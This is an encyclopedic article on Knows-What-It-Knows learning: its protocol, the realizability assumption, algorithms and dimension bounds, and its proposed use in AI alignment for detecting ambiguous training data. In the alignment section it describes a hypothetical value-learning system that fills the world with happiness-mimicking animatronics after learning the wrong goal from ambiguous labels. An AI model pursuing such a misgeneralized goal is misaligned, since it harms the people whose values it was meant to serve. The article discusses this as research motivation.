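# Knows-what-it-knows learning and its reliance on a correct hypothesis in the class

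## The KWIK protocol and the realizability assumption

Knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning is a framework in machine learning theory for algorithms that may decline to predict. A KWIK learner receives inputs one at a time and must respond to each with either an accurate prediction or "I don't know" (written ⊥). It may answer ⊥ only a limited number of times per run. Li, Littman and Walsh introduced the framework in *Knows What It Knows* (2008) for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and observing what follows. In 2016, researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, proposed it as a model for systems that notice when their training data don't settle a question. Theorists who study abstention still refer to it, including in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) and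 *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026).

Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, motivates learners that can abstain with the example of a general practitioner seeing a patient with ambiguous symptoms. A wrong diagnosis can be catastrophic, while a referral to a specialist takes time and money. A doctor who referred every patient would never misdiagnose anyone but would be useless, so KWIK limits the number of ⊥ answers as well as forbidding errors.

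The promise of accuracy depends on an assumption called realizability: the true rule must be one of the candidates that the learner considers.

### One run of the protocol

The framework needs a set of inputs X, a set of outputs Y and a hypothesis class H, which is the set of candidate functions from X to Y that the learner considers. The target, h∗, is the function that generates the correct outputs. The learner and its environment both know H and two numbers, ε and δ, before the run begins. The environment then fixes a target h∗ from H, and it may pick whichever one makes the learner's task hardest. Each round goes as follows:

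1. The environment chooses an input x, in any way it likes, and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner outputs a prediction ŷ from Y, or it outputs ⊥.
3. After a prediction, the learner sees no label. The prediction must lie within ε of the correct output y = h∗(x), and a single one outside that range makes the entire run a failure.
4. After ⊥, the learner receives an observation z of the correct output.

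The accuracy parameter ε is a tolerance on each prediction. For yes-or-no outputs coded as 0 and 1, any ε below 1 requires the prediction to be exactly right. The parameter δ limits the probability that a run fails, and is needed mainly because observations can be noisy. In the simplest setting, the observation z equals the true output y, but z may also be y plus random noise with mean zero, or a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability y. An unlucky string of flips can mislead any learner, so no algorithm could guarantee success in every run of the coin-flip setting.

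The KWIK bound, B(ε, δ), is the maximum number of times the learner answers ⊥ in a run. Li and colleagues want it to grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H. For example, their bound for learning a coin's bias is about 185 flips when ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05.

In this protocol, the learner outputs ⊥ to decline to predict, and it sees the label only when it does so. It is therefore never told that a prediction was wrong. In the later paper *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum instead reveal the correct answer after every round. Balsubramani points out that this change is consistent with the original framework, because a learner that makes no mistakes gains nothing from labels it has already predicted correctly. That reasoning fails if the learner can be certain but wrong, because a label shown after the prediction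 would then expose an error that the original protocol leaves hidden.

The definition contains two requirements, and they have different conditions attached:

- **Accuracy.** If h∗ belongs to H, then with probability at least 1 − δ every prediction in the run lies within ε of the correct output.
- **Bound on ⊥.** The learner answers ⊥ at most B(ε, δ) times, whether or not h∗ belongs to H.

Li and colleagues state explicitly that the bound on ⊥ answers holds even when the target lies outside the class, although the outputs then "need not be accurate". Once a learner facing such a target has used up its allowed ⊥ answers, it must predict, and the definition doesn't limit how inaccurate those predictions can be.

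### A route with one unknown cost

Li and colleagues explain the idea with a navigation task. A graph has three paths from start to finish. Each edge has a three-element vector of zeros and ones, which the agent can see. The cost of crossing an edge is the dot product of its vector with a fixed weight vector, w = [1, 2, 0], which the agent does not know. The agent travels from start to finish repeatedly, observes the true cost of each edge it crosses, and should make as few trips as possible on any path but the lowest-cost one.

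All three paths contain four edges with the vector [1, 1, 1], each costing 3. The top path adds two edges with the vector [0, 0, 1], which cost nothing, for a total of 12. The middle path adds one edge with the vector [1, 0, 0] and costs 13. The bottom path adds [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0], for a total of 14. (The paper first gives the bottom path as 15, but its edges sum to 14, the figure its own later reasoning arrives at.)

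An agent that uses ordinary regression starts with the middle path, which has the fewest edges. It observes four times that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and once that [1, 0, 0] costs 1. The weight vector [1, 1, 1] is the shortest one that fits these data exactly, so a standard least-squares routine could well return it. With those weights, the agent estimates that the three paths cost 14, 13 and 14. It takes the middle path again, sees the same edges at the same costs, and has no reason to change its estimates. It therefore keeps taking the path that costs 13 and never tries the one that costs 12.

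A KWIK learner predicts only what the observations determine. Here they fix the first weight at 1 and the sum of the other two at 2, so every weight vector of the form [1, 2 − t, t] remains possible. The edge [0, 1, 1] costs 2 whatever t is, because its vector equals [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0] and its cost must be 3 − 1. The learner can therefore predict that the bottom path costs 14 without having walked it. The edge [0, 0, 1] costs t, and the learner answers ⊥ because the observations don't determine t.

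The agent still has to choose a path, so Li and colleagues have it provisionally assume that the unknown cost is zero. This is the most optimistic assumption possible if costs cannot be negative, so the agent takes the top path on its second trip. There it observes that [0, 0, 1] costs 0, which determines t. It now knows the costs of three linearly independent vectors, so it can compute the cost of any edge, and it takes the top path from then on. In general, whenever such an agent takes a path that is not the cheapest, it learns the cost of a vector linearly independent of all those it has seen. A d-dimensional space has at most d linearly independent vectors, so the agent makes at most d such trips.

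The regression agent's estimate fits the data as well as the true weights do, but the agent never checks whether other weights would fit too.

### Why the framework came from reinforcement learning

In the navigation task, the agent's estimates determine which edges it crosses, and therefore which costs it observes. This feedback loop occurs throughout reinforcement learning. Before 2008, several algorithms with proven limits on how much experience they need handled it by tracking what they had already learned well enough. Li and colleagues give the example of Rmax, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002.

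Rmax operates in a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The algorithm estimates each of these probabilities from experience. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from the true mean, to decide whether an estimate is accurate enough to count as known. It treats the other estimates as unknown and encourages the agent to gather more experience of the states and actions involved. This gives a polynomial limit on the number of time steps in which the agent's behaviour is far from optimal.

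Li and colleagues wanted to identify the properties of a learning algorithm that make this kind of argument work. Accurate predictions let the agent plan. The answer ⊥ marks the places worth exploring, and the limit on how often the algorithm can answer ⊥ ensures that exploration ends. The connection holds well beyond Rmax. According to *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011), a reinforcement learner that learns a model of its environment is efficient if its model-learning component is efficient in the KWIK sense.

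This origin also explains why the protocol has an adversary, even though nobody need be working against the learner. The inputs depend on the agent's actions, which depend on its earlier predictions, and this dependence is too complicated to describe with a probability distribution fixed in advance. A guarantee that holds for every possible sequence of inputs covers whatever sequence the agent produces. Li and colleagues also suggest uses outside reinforcement learning, including anomaly detection and problems where mistakes have serious consequences.

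### How KWIK differs from PAC and mistake-bound learning

KWIK combines features of two older models, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning and the mistake-bound model. PAC learning builds on Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), and the mistake-bound model goes back to Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988).

| | PAC | Mistake-bound | KWIK |
|---|---|---|---|
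| Source of the inputs | Independent draws from one fixed distribution | An adversary | An adversary |
| When labels come | With an initial batch of examples | After each prediction | Only after ⊥ |
| Errors allowed | A small error rate on new draws from the same distribution | A limited number over the run | None larger than ε, except in failed runs |
| Quantity to keep small | Training examples | Mistakes | Uses of ⊥ |

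Li and colleagues loosely describe KWIK as like PAC in forbidding mistakes. In PAC learning, ε usually limits the share of new inputs the learner may get wrong, whereas in KWIK it limits how far off any one prediction may be. A PAC learner can therefore be badly wrong on rare inputs and still meet its guarantee, but a KWIK learner cannot. The PAC guarantee also no longer holds if inputs stop coming from the training distribution, which tends to happen when a learner's actions change what it sees.

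The mistake-bound model handles arbitrary inputs, but it relies on the learner finding out whenever it errs. The regression agent in the navigation task doesn't find out, because it overestimates the cost of the top path and therefore avoids it.

Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same bound if it guesses wherever it would have answered ⊥. Any mistake-bound learner can in turn be converted into a PAC learner for the same class. The reverse conversions do not work in general, and the gap between mistake-bound and KWIK learning can be very large. Sayedi and colleagues illustrate it with a class in which each hypothesis labels exactly one string of n bits positive and every other string negative. A mistake-bound learner answers "negative" until it is wrong once, which identifies the target. A KWIK learner may not risk a wrong answer, so in the worst case it answers ⊥ on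 2ⁿ − 1 different strings, which is more than a million for n = 20. Conjunctions of n Boolean variables (rules such as "A and C and not D") show a similar gap. A mistake-bound learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes on them, while the number of ⊥ answers from a KWIK learner can grow like 2 to the power n/2.

Sayedi and colleagues place mistake-bound learners, which may never answer ⊥, and KWIK learners, which may never err, at opposite ends of one scale. Learners that may make a small number of mistakes fall in between, and they often need far fewer ⊥ answers than KWIK learners.

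The requirement that a learner say "I don't know" instead of making an error predates 2008. Sayedi and colleagues trace it to earlier work under the name "reliable learning". Other researchers had also built online learners that request only some labels. In selective sampling, for example, the learner requests labels at random, with a probability that changes over time, and the theorems bound the expected number of mistakes. Li and colleagues note that such methods are not KWIK learners without modification, because a KWIK learner must, with high probability, make no mistakes in the whole run.

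### What realizability assumes

Realizability is the assumption that h∗ belongs to H. When it fails, researchers call the problem unrealizable or misspecified, and they often call learning without the assumption agnostic. KWIK assumes realizability, as does the textbook definition of PAC learnability by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, which requires a learner to succeed only when the assumption holds. Stefanus (2018) reproduces this definition in *Foundations for Machine Learning*.

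The realizability assumption requires that some member of the hypothesis class match the target, but outcomes can still be random. The next flip of a biased coin is unpredictable, yet the problem is realizable because the target is the probability of heads and the class contains every possible probability. In the navigation task, H contains every function that computes an edge's cost as a weighted sum of the entries in its vector. This class is infinite but still narrow. If an edge cost extra whenever its second and third entries were both 1 and its first was 0, no weighted sum could match all the costs, and the learner would still deduce that [0, 1, 1] costs 2, without signaling any uncertainty.

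If X is finite and labels are free of noise, letting H contain every function from X to Y guarantees realizability. But a label for one input then gives no information about any other, so the learner has to answer ⊥ once for every distinct input it meets. To predict on inputs it has not seen, a learner needs a class that leaves some functions out, and the target could be one of them. In the earlier example, the agent could validly infer the cost of the bottom path without taking it because the class excluded every cost function that is not a weighted sum.

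KWIK allows no mistakes, so the realizability assumption is harder to relax there than in models that allow some. Balsubramani credits Li and his co-authors with observing that the accuracy requirement makes no sense once the target may lie outside H, so any extension to that case has to weaken that requirement. In 2008 they had no such extension. The last of their four open problems, which they single out as a particular concern for applying KWIK to real-life data, reads in part, "How can KWIK be adapted to apply in the unrealizable setting". Three years later, *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* took up the question and called the assumption a major limitation of the standard framework.

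## How KWIK learners decide when to answer

Before responding to an input, a KWIK learner must test whether the labels it has seen leave only one acceptable output. Li and colleagues had no test that covers every hypothesis class, so they collected algorithms for particular classes. The proofs generally have two parts. The first shows that the learner can answer ⊥ only a limited number of times, usually because each ⊥ uses up something finite. The second shows that the predictions are accurate, and this is the part that depends on the target belonging to H.

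### Enumeration

The enumeration algorithm works for any finite class when labels are free of noise. It stores the version space, meaning the hypotheses that the labels seen so far haven't ruled out. At the start this is all of H. For each input x, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the output that every remaining hypothesis gives for x.
2. If these outputs are all the same, it predicts that output.
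3. If they differ, it answers ⊥, observes the label, and deletes every hypothesis that gave a different output.

The algorithm answers ⊥ only when at least two remaining hypotheses disagree. The label must then contradict at least one of them, so each ⊥ eliminates at least one hypothesis. Once only one hypothesis remains, the algorithm never answers ⊥ again, so it answers ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times. This bound holds regardless of how the labels are generated.

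The accuracy argument does depend on where the labels come from. If the target belongs to H and generates the labels, they never contradict it, so the algorithm never deletes it. Whenever the remaining hypotheses agree, their answer is correct because the target is among them. If the target is not in H, the remaining hypotheses can agree on a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues illustrate the enumeration algorithm with a bar that has n patrons. A fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is present and another, the peacemaker, is absent. The owner sees who is in the bar and wants to predict whether there will be a fight, without knowing who the two are. A learner that memorizes outcomes may have to answer ⊥ once for each of the 2ⁿ possible groups. Enumeration answers ⊥ at most n(n − 1) − 1 times, because there are only n(n − 1) ways to assign the two roles. (The 2008 paper omits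 the final −1, which the 2011 journal version includes.) With 20 patrons, the maximum is 379 instead of 1,048,576.

With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six hypotheses. Suppose Ann and Bob come in without Cal. There will be a fight if Cal is the peacemaker, and no fight otherwise, so the learner answers ⊥. If it then observes a fight, Cal must be the peacemaker and only two hypotheses remain. The learner can now predict no fight for any group that includes Cal, even one it has never seen. If Ann comes alone, it answers ⊥ once more and learns from the outcome whether she or Bob is the instigator.

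### Classes with infinitely many hypotheses

A learner can't enumerate infinitely many hypotheses, but the structure of a class sometimes makes enumeration unnecessary. The navigation task in the previous section was an example of noiseless linear regression, and the same method works for vectors of any length d.

The learner stores a set of linearly independent inputs x₁, …, xₘ and their labels y₁, …, yₘ. For a new input x, it looks for coefficients a₁, …, aₘ such that x = a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ. If they exist, it predicts a₁y₁ + … + aₘyₘ. If they don't, it answers ⊥ ("I don't know") and adds x and its label to the store. Each ⊥ adds a linearly independent vector, so there can be at most d of them, where d is the number of entries in each input. The predictions are guaranteed to be correct only if the target is a weighted sum of the input's entries. In that case, each label yᵢ equals w·xᵢ, where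 w is the true weight vector, so the prediction equals w·x.

In another of Li and colleagues' examples, each input is a point in the plane and the correct output is its distance from an unknown point c. After one ⊥, the learner can place c on a circle around the first input. A second ⊥ gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, either of which could be c. These points are mirror images across the line through the first two inputs, so every point on that line is equally far from both. The learner can therefore predict correctly for any input on the line and needs a third ⊥ only for an input off it. The third circle then identifies c. In d dimensions, the same method needs at most d + 1 uses of ⊥.

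An adversary could keep choosing inputs on that line, and the learner would then never find c, but it only has to predict the outputs for the inputs it receives. As in linear regression, the proof uses realizability when it turns labels into constraints. The conclusion that c lies on a circle follows only if the label is a distance from a fixed point.

### Learning from noisy labels

When labels are noisy, a single observation no longer rules out a hypothesis, so the learner has to average observations. The simplest case is a coin with an unknown probability p of landing heads. The learner stores the number of flips it has seen, T, and the share that came up heads, p̂. It answers ⊥ until T is large enough, then predicts p̂.

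Hoeffding's inequality determines how large T must be. It limits the probability that p̂ is more than ε away from p to at most 2exp(−2Tε²). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

T ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs 738 flips, about four times the 185 needed when ε is 0.1. Lowering the permitted failure probability δ from 0.05 to 0.01 adds far fewer flips, raising the number from 185 to 265 when ε is 0.1. If the learner could observe p directly, a single ⊥ would be enough.

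Realizability here assumes only that the coin's bias is fixed. If the bias changed from flip to flip, p̂ would estimate the average of past biases, which could be far from the current one.

Noisy linear regression combines averaging with the linear algebra described above. Suppose the learner writes a new input x as a combination of earlier inputs, with coefficients a₁, …, aₘ, and predicts the same combination of their noisy labels. The prediction equals w·x plus the same combination of the noise terms. If the noise terms are independent with standard deviation σ, the error has standard deviation σ√(a₁² + … + aₘ²). For an input seen m times before, each coefficient can be 1/m, and this falls to σ/√m. For an input that differs greatly from earlier ones, the coefficients may be large and magnify the noise.

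The algorithm Li and colleagues describe, from earlier work by Strehl and Littman, therefore runs two checks. The first is on how many earlier samples there are and how close they are to the new input. The second is on whether those samples suit a least-squares estimate. If either fails, the learner answers ⊥. The KWIK bound is of order d³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, compared with d in the noise-free case. Doubling the number of dimensions multiplies this bound by about 8, and halving ε multiplies it by about 16. Accuracy again requires a linear target, because otherwise the combination of earlier labels may not average out to the right value.

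Li and colleagues had no general method for making a noise-free KWIK algorithm work with noisy labels, and listed finding one as an open problem. For instance, they had no bound for a noisy version of the distance example.

### Combining several learners

A designer who is unsure which class contains the target can run several KWIK learners at once, each with a different class. The union algorithm does this for noise-free labels and requires the target to belong to at least one of the k classes H₁, …, Hₖ.

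For each input, the algorithm collects a response from every active learner. If they all give the same prediction, the algorithm returns it. If any of them answers ⊥, or if two predictions differ, the algorithm answers ⊥ and observes the label. It then passes the label to the learners that answered ⊥ and permanently removes any learner that made a wrong prediction.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the target is either a distance |x − c| from an unknown point c on the number line or a straight line mx + b. The run goes as follows:

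| Input | Distance learner | Straight-line learner | Union algorithm | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | 2 |
| 8 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | 4 |
| 1 | 3 (c = 4) | 5/3 (m = 1/3, b = 4/3) | ⊥ | 3 |

Only one member of each learner's class fits the first two labels, so each learner predicts the third label instead of answering "I don't know." The third label contradicts the straight-line learner's prediction, so the algorithm removes that learner and uses the distance learner from then on.

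If the individual learners have KWIK bounds B₁, …, Bₖ, the union algorithm answers ⊥ at most B₁ + … + Bₖ + (k − 1) times. Each ⊥ occurs either because some learner answered ⊥ or because two learners disagreed. Each disagreement removes at least one learner, so there can be at most k − 1 disagreements. (The 2008 paper prints the last term as 1 − k, but its proof and the journal version both give k − 1.) In the example, the bound is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, but the algorithm answered ⊥ only 3 times because the two learners answered ⊥ on the same inputs.

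The accuracy proof needs one learner whose class contains the target. That learner never makes a wrong prediction, so the algorithm never removes it, and any unanimous prediction must match its own. The other learners' classes may not contain the target. The straight-line learner's class didn't, yet the count above still relies on its bound of 2. This is a practical reason for the KWIK definition to require that the bound on ⊥ hold even when the target is outside the class.

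Li and colleagues also give a version for noisy labels. With two learners, it runs each to a tolerance of ε/4. If their predictions differ by at most ε, it predicts the midpoint, which is within 3ε/4 of the truth if one of them is accurate. If they differ by more, it answers ⊥ and adds each learner's squared error to that learner's running total. After enough disagreements, it removes the learner with the larger total. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their formula requires about 3,300 disagreements, whereas one is enough without noise.

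### From accurate predictions to good actions

Other combinations let a KWIK learner model an entire environment. If the inputs fall into separate groups, a learner can run a different algorithm on each group, and the total number of ⊥ answers is at most the sum of the individual bounds. With k groups, each algorithm must limit its failure probability to δ/k so that the overall failure probability is at most δ.

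Li and colleagues apply this to a Markov decision process with n states and m actions. Each combination of state, action and next state has an unknown probability, so the learner has n²m coins to estimate, or 400 with 10 states and 4 actions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, each coin now needs 485 observations instead of 185, and the bound for the whole model is 194,000. Rmax and similar algorithms learn in essentially this way.

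More complex environments need more layers. In a factored process, the state has several components, and each component's next value may depend on only a few others. Li and colleagues build a four-layer learner for this case. The first layer consists of coin learners that estimate the individual probabilities. The second assigns a coin learner to each combination of relevant values and action, and the third puts the components together. The top layer uses the noisy union algorithm to learn which components depend on which.

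The 2011 journal version of the KWIK paper presents an agent called KWIK-Rmax, which can use any KWIK learner as its model of the environment. When the learner answers ⊥ for a state and action, the agent plans as if they led to the highest possible reward. It then follows the plan and passes what it observes back to the learner. The theorem states that if the class of models has a polynomial KWIK bound, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent's policy is more than ε worse than optimal on only polynomially many steps.

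If the agent's current plan has a fair chance of soon reaching a state and action that the learner can't predict, the agent will probably collect a new label before long, and the KWIK bound limits how often this can happen. Otherwise, the plan depends almost entirely on accurate predictions, and no alternative can be much better because the agent was optimistic about everything the learner couldn't predict. This conclusion requires every prediction other than ⊥ to be close to the truth, which is why the theorem needs the real environment to belong to the class of models.

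### The price of certainty

Some simple classes have no polynomial KWIK bound. The conjunctions from the previous section show why. A mistake-bound learner can store the most demanding conjunction that fits the labels so far and answer "false" whenever this conjunction is false. It starts with the conjunction of every variable and every negated variable, which no input can satisfy. Its first mistake is on an input for which the target is true, and it then deletes the n conditions that this input violates. After each later mistake it deletes at least one of the n remaining conditions, so it makes at most n + 1 mistakes.

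A KWIK learner can't guess "false" in this way. It has to wait for labels on the inputs it is unsure about, and a "false" label shows only that at least one condition failed.

The number of ⊥ answers can grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. Suppose the variables are grouped into n/2 pairs and the only hypotheses are the 2^(n/2) conjunctions that contain exactly one variable from each pair. An input in which exactly one variable from each pair is true satisfies exactly one of these conjunctions. The environment can present such inputs one after another and label each "false", which eliminates one conjunction each time. The learner must answer ⊥ until only one conjunction remains, or 2^(n/2) − 1 times. For n = 20 that is 1,023 times, compared with at most 21 mistakes. If the conjunctions may contain negated variables, they include the single-string rules from the previous section,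 and the number rises to at least 2ⁿ − 1.

### A dimension for KWIK learning

Theorists often summarize the difficulty of learning a class with a single number, called a dimension. In the mistake-bound model, for example, the Littlestone dimension equals the best possible worst-case number of mistakes. Li and colleagues asked in 2008 whether some dimension could play this role for KWIK. The size of the class is not precise enough, since it gives a bound of 5 for the bar with three patrons, while enumeration answers ⊥ at most 4 times on any sequence of evenings.

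Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the exact number for yes-or-no labels without noise. Their dimension covers learners with any mistake budget, and a budget of zero gives KWIK. In that case, they define the dimension K(H) of a finite class step by step:

- If H contains one hypothesis, K(H) = 0.
- Otherwise, K(H) = 1 + the largest possible value of K(H′), where H′ is the set of hypotheses left after the learner observes a label for some input on which members of H disagree.

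In the three-patron bar, if the six hypotheses disagree about the first group, the outcome leaves either two or four of them. Four hypotheses allow at most three more uses of ⊥, so K(H) can't exceed 4. The environment can force four uses by presenting Ann alone, then Ann and Bob, then Bob alone, then Bob and Cal, with no fight on any evening. At least two hypotheses remain possible before each label.

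Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that no deterministic learner with a mistake budget of zero can guarantee fewer than K(H) uses of ⊥. Such a learner can't risk a prediction when the remaining hypotheses disagree about an input, because the prediction could be wrong. Their optimal algorithm answers exactly when the remaining hypotheses all agree. Enumeration follows the same rule, so it is also optimal, although |H| − 1 often overstates how many times it uses ⊥. Both the lower bound and the algorithm's guarantee assume that some hypothesis in H fits all the labels.

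Researchers in reinforcement learning had independently arrived at the same quantity. Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to analyze how much an agent must explore. Hanneke (2024), in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*, describes the version for discrete labels as the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each label is still uncertain given the earlier labels. For yes-or-no labels, this length equals K(H).

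The dimension varies widely between classes that look equally simple. The table compares it with the worst-case number of mistakes in the mistake-bound model.

| Class | Number of hypotheses | Mistakes | Uses of ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules true for exactly one string of 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,575 |
| Thresholds on 20 ordered points | 21 | 4 | 20 |
| Parities of 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 |

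A parity rule gives whether the number of ones in a chosen subset of the bits is odd or even. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows that parities on d bits have eluder dimension at most d, because they are linear functions in arithmetic modulo 2. The learner can therefore use the regression method from earlier in this section and answer ⊥ only on inputs that are linearly independent of earlier ones. This also saves computation, since enumeration would check more than a million hypotheses for each input.

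The other two rows show patterns in which a learner needs many labels before it can be certain. In a star pattern, each of many hypotheses differs from a base hypothesis on a single input, so ruling one out does not help rule out the others. In a threshold pattern, the hypotheses switch from one label to the other at different points along a sequence. The environment can move through the sequence one point at a time, so that each label eliminates only one hypothesis. Li, Foster and colleagues prove that any class with a large eluder dimension contains at least one of these patterns, although the pattern's length may be only logarithmic in the dimension.

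Hanneke proves that the dimension always lies between log₂|H| and |H| − 1 for yes-or-no labels. The lower limit holds because the environment can pick any input on which the remaining hypotheses disagree and reveal the label that at least half of them give. Each ⊥ then removes at most half of the version space, so the learner must answer ⊥ at least log₂|H| times. In an infinite class, at least one of the two labels always leaves infinitely many hypotheses, so the environment can continue forever.

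It follows that no deterministic KWIK learner has a finite bound for any infinite class of yes-or-no concepts, even without noise. This excludes basic classes such as thresholds on the real line and linear classifiers. Linear regression and the distance example avoid the problem because their outputs are real numbers, so a single exact label can rule out almost the entire class.

For real-valued functions, the eluder dimension depends on a tolerance ε. Li, Foster and colleagues define it as the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each input xᵢ has a function fᵢ in the class that meets two conditions. The function differs from the target f∗ by more than ε at xᵢ, and its squared differences from f∗ on all earlier inputs sum to at most ε². For linear functions of d variables, the dimension is of order d·log(R/ε), where R is an upper bound on the size of the weights.

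The dimension is much larger for a ReLU unit, a standard component of neural networks. The unit computes a weighted sum plus a constant and replaces negative results with zero. Li, Foster and colleagues prove that its dimension is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2), which is ten billion for R = 1, ε = 0.025 and d = 20. Their proof uses ReLU functions that are zero on most of a sphere and rise to a small bump in one spot. Exponentially many of these bumps fit on the sphere without overlapping, which makes this another star pattern. The construction also applies to KWIK. Even if the target is zero everywhere, a learner whose tolerance is less than half the height of a bump must answer ⊥ at the center of each one.

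Hanneke shows that covering numbers determine whether this version of the dimension is finite. A covering number is the smallest number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class within a given distance on all inputs. It plays the same role here as |H| does for yes-or-no labels.

These results answer the 2008 question for deterministic learners and yes-or-no labels without noise. They are less precise for real-valued outputs. For linear functions without noise, the eluder dimension grows with log(R/ε), whereas the regression algorithm needs only d uses of ⊥ at any tolerance. Researchers mainly use the real-valued version to bound an exploring agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Li, Foster and colleagues note that these bounds can also be too loose. None of these dimensions gives the optimal number of ⊥ answers when labels are noisy.

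## Why alignment researchers proposed KWIK for detecting ambiguity

A KWIK learner asks for a label when its remaining hypotheses disagree about an input. AI alignment researchers wanted systems to do something similar when learning what people want. Someone who trains a system with examples usually has one concept in mind, but the examples may fit several. The system should notice this and ask which one the person meant. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, calls this problem inductive ambiguity identification. Of the existing methods they review, KWIK comes closest to the guarantee they wanted.

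### Origins in value learning

The agenda came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had been working on the problem since at least 2014. In that year's agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein compare learning human values to recognizing cats. Writing a rule by hand to identify cats in images is implausibly difficult, but a program can learn to recognize them from labeled examples. A system might learn which outcomes people value in the same way.

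Suppose the training set contains many scenes of happy people labeled "good" and many scenes of needless suffering labeled "bad". The simplest rule that fits these labels may be that anything human-shaped that looks happy is valuable. A system that acted on this rule might build many simple animatronics that mimic happiness. The labels don't contradict this rule because the training set contains no animatronics.

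Soares and Fallenstein posed "ambiguity identification" as the open technical problem of how a system, given a training set and a model of the world, can find the dimensions that the training data don't cover. The system could then ask its operators about cases that resemble the training data but differ along one of those dimensions.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, adds that the people preparing the data may not notice the gaps, because the missing cases can seem too obvious to include. But a system that asks questions may ask many unimportant ones before it reaches an important one. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and the programmers lose interest before it asks whether the happy-looking figures need to have brains.

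KWIK limits the number of questions but doesn't put the important ones first. For some classes, such as the conjunctions in the previous section, the limit is also very high.

### The tank parable

Taylor and colleagues introduce the problem with a version of a story in which the US Army built a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It performed so well with so little training data that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that every picture of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every picture of a US tank on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to tell bright images from dark ones.

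Taylor and colleagues call the story a parable, and it probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, which contradict each other on basic details. The 2016 agenda cites a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call the story a "legend". In their version, the network has to find tanks hidden in a wood, not tell Soviet tanks from American ones. They put the tanks in the sunny pictures, while Soares, citing the same article, puts them in the cloudy ones. A project in the early 1960s did try to recognize tanks in aerial photographs, but its published accounts mention no such failure. The story may have grown out of a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference about this kind of research.

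The agenda includes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich's account of a similar error in his own laboratory. A classifier there identified types of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The laboratory had made the slides for different types on different days, and the classifier was using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied from day to day.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger of biased data and distracts from larger risks, such as AI systems that optimize for the wrong goals. In value learning, though, the two problems are connected. The system in the animatronics example acquires the wrong goal because its training data are ambiguous.

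### How a KWIK learner would handle the tanks

Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses, one that the user cares about tank type and one that the user cares about brightness. The training data contain only the first two kinds of picture in this table.

| Picture | Label if tank type matters | Label if brightness matters | Learner's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, bright | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet |
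| US tank, dark | US | US | US |
| US tank, bright | US | Soviet | ⊥ |
| Soviet tank, dark | Soviet | US | ⊥, unless a label has already settled the question |

No number of extra pictures of the first two kinds would distinguish between the hypotheses. When a bright picture of a US tank arrives, the hypotheses disagree and the learner answers ⊥. A person labels the picture "US", which rules out the brightness hypothesis. The learner can then classify dark pictures of Soviet tanks correctly without having seen one. With two hypotheses, it never needs to answer ⊥ more than once.

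This works because "tank type" was already among the hypotheses. A learner that considered only brightness would have no competing hypothesis, so it would confidently call the bright US tank Soviet.

Arbital's article *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes another way for a system to ask the wrong questions. A system that had settled on brightness might try to find exactly how bright a picture must be by generating random patches of pixels at intermediate levels of brightness and asking the user to classify each one. The user, not knowing what the system was testing, would answer "not a tank" every time, and the system would conclude that only quite bright pictures count. It would have refined the wrong concept without detecting that another one also fits the data.

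A KWIK learner asks only about inputs it receives, so it would not produce random patches of pixels. But it cannot find a concept that its designers left out. Arbital doesn't list KWIK among its suggested approaches, some of which are aimed at this gap. One is to block the concept that a system has already learned, train it again, and see whether it finds a substantially different concept that also fits.

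One reader of the Arbital article doubts that detecting ambiguity is the hard part. A moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would say if shown two possible classifications of a new image, so the difficulty may lie in making the system care about the answer. Another commenter replies that we can't assume the system could make this prediction while it is still learning what a "user" is and what the user "wants", so at least its earliest inferences would need some other safeguard.

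### Why other methods fell short

Taylor and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems need guarantees as strong as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes," because a small mistake can have catastrophic consequences. They cite KWIK as a precedent.

A Bayesian classifier assigns probabilities to the possible values of its parameters. If one parameter represented how much light levels matter, the classifier could automatically become uncertain about a bright picture of a US tank. But it needs the right parameters, much as a KWIK learner needs the right hypotheses, and providing them is difficult. Neural networks trained in the usual way did not identify ambiguities by default and were notoriously overconfident.

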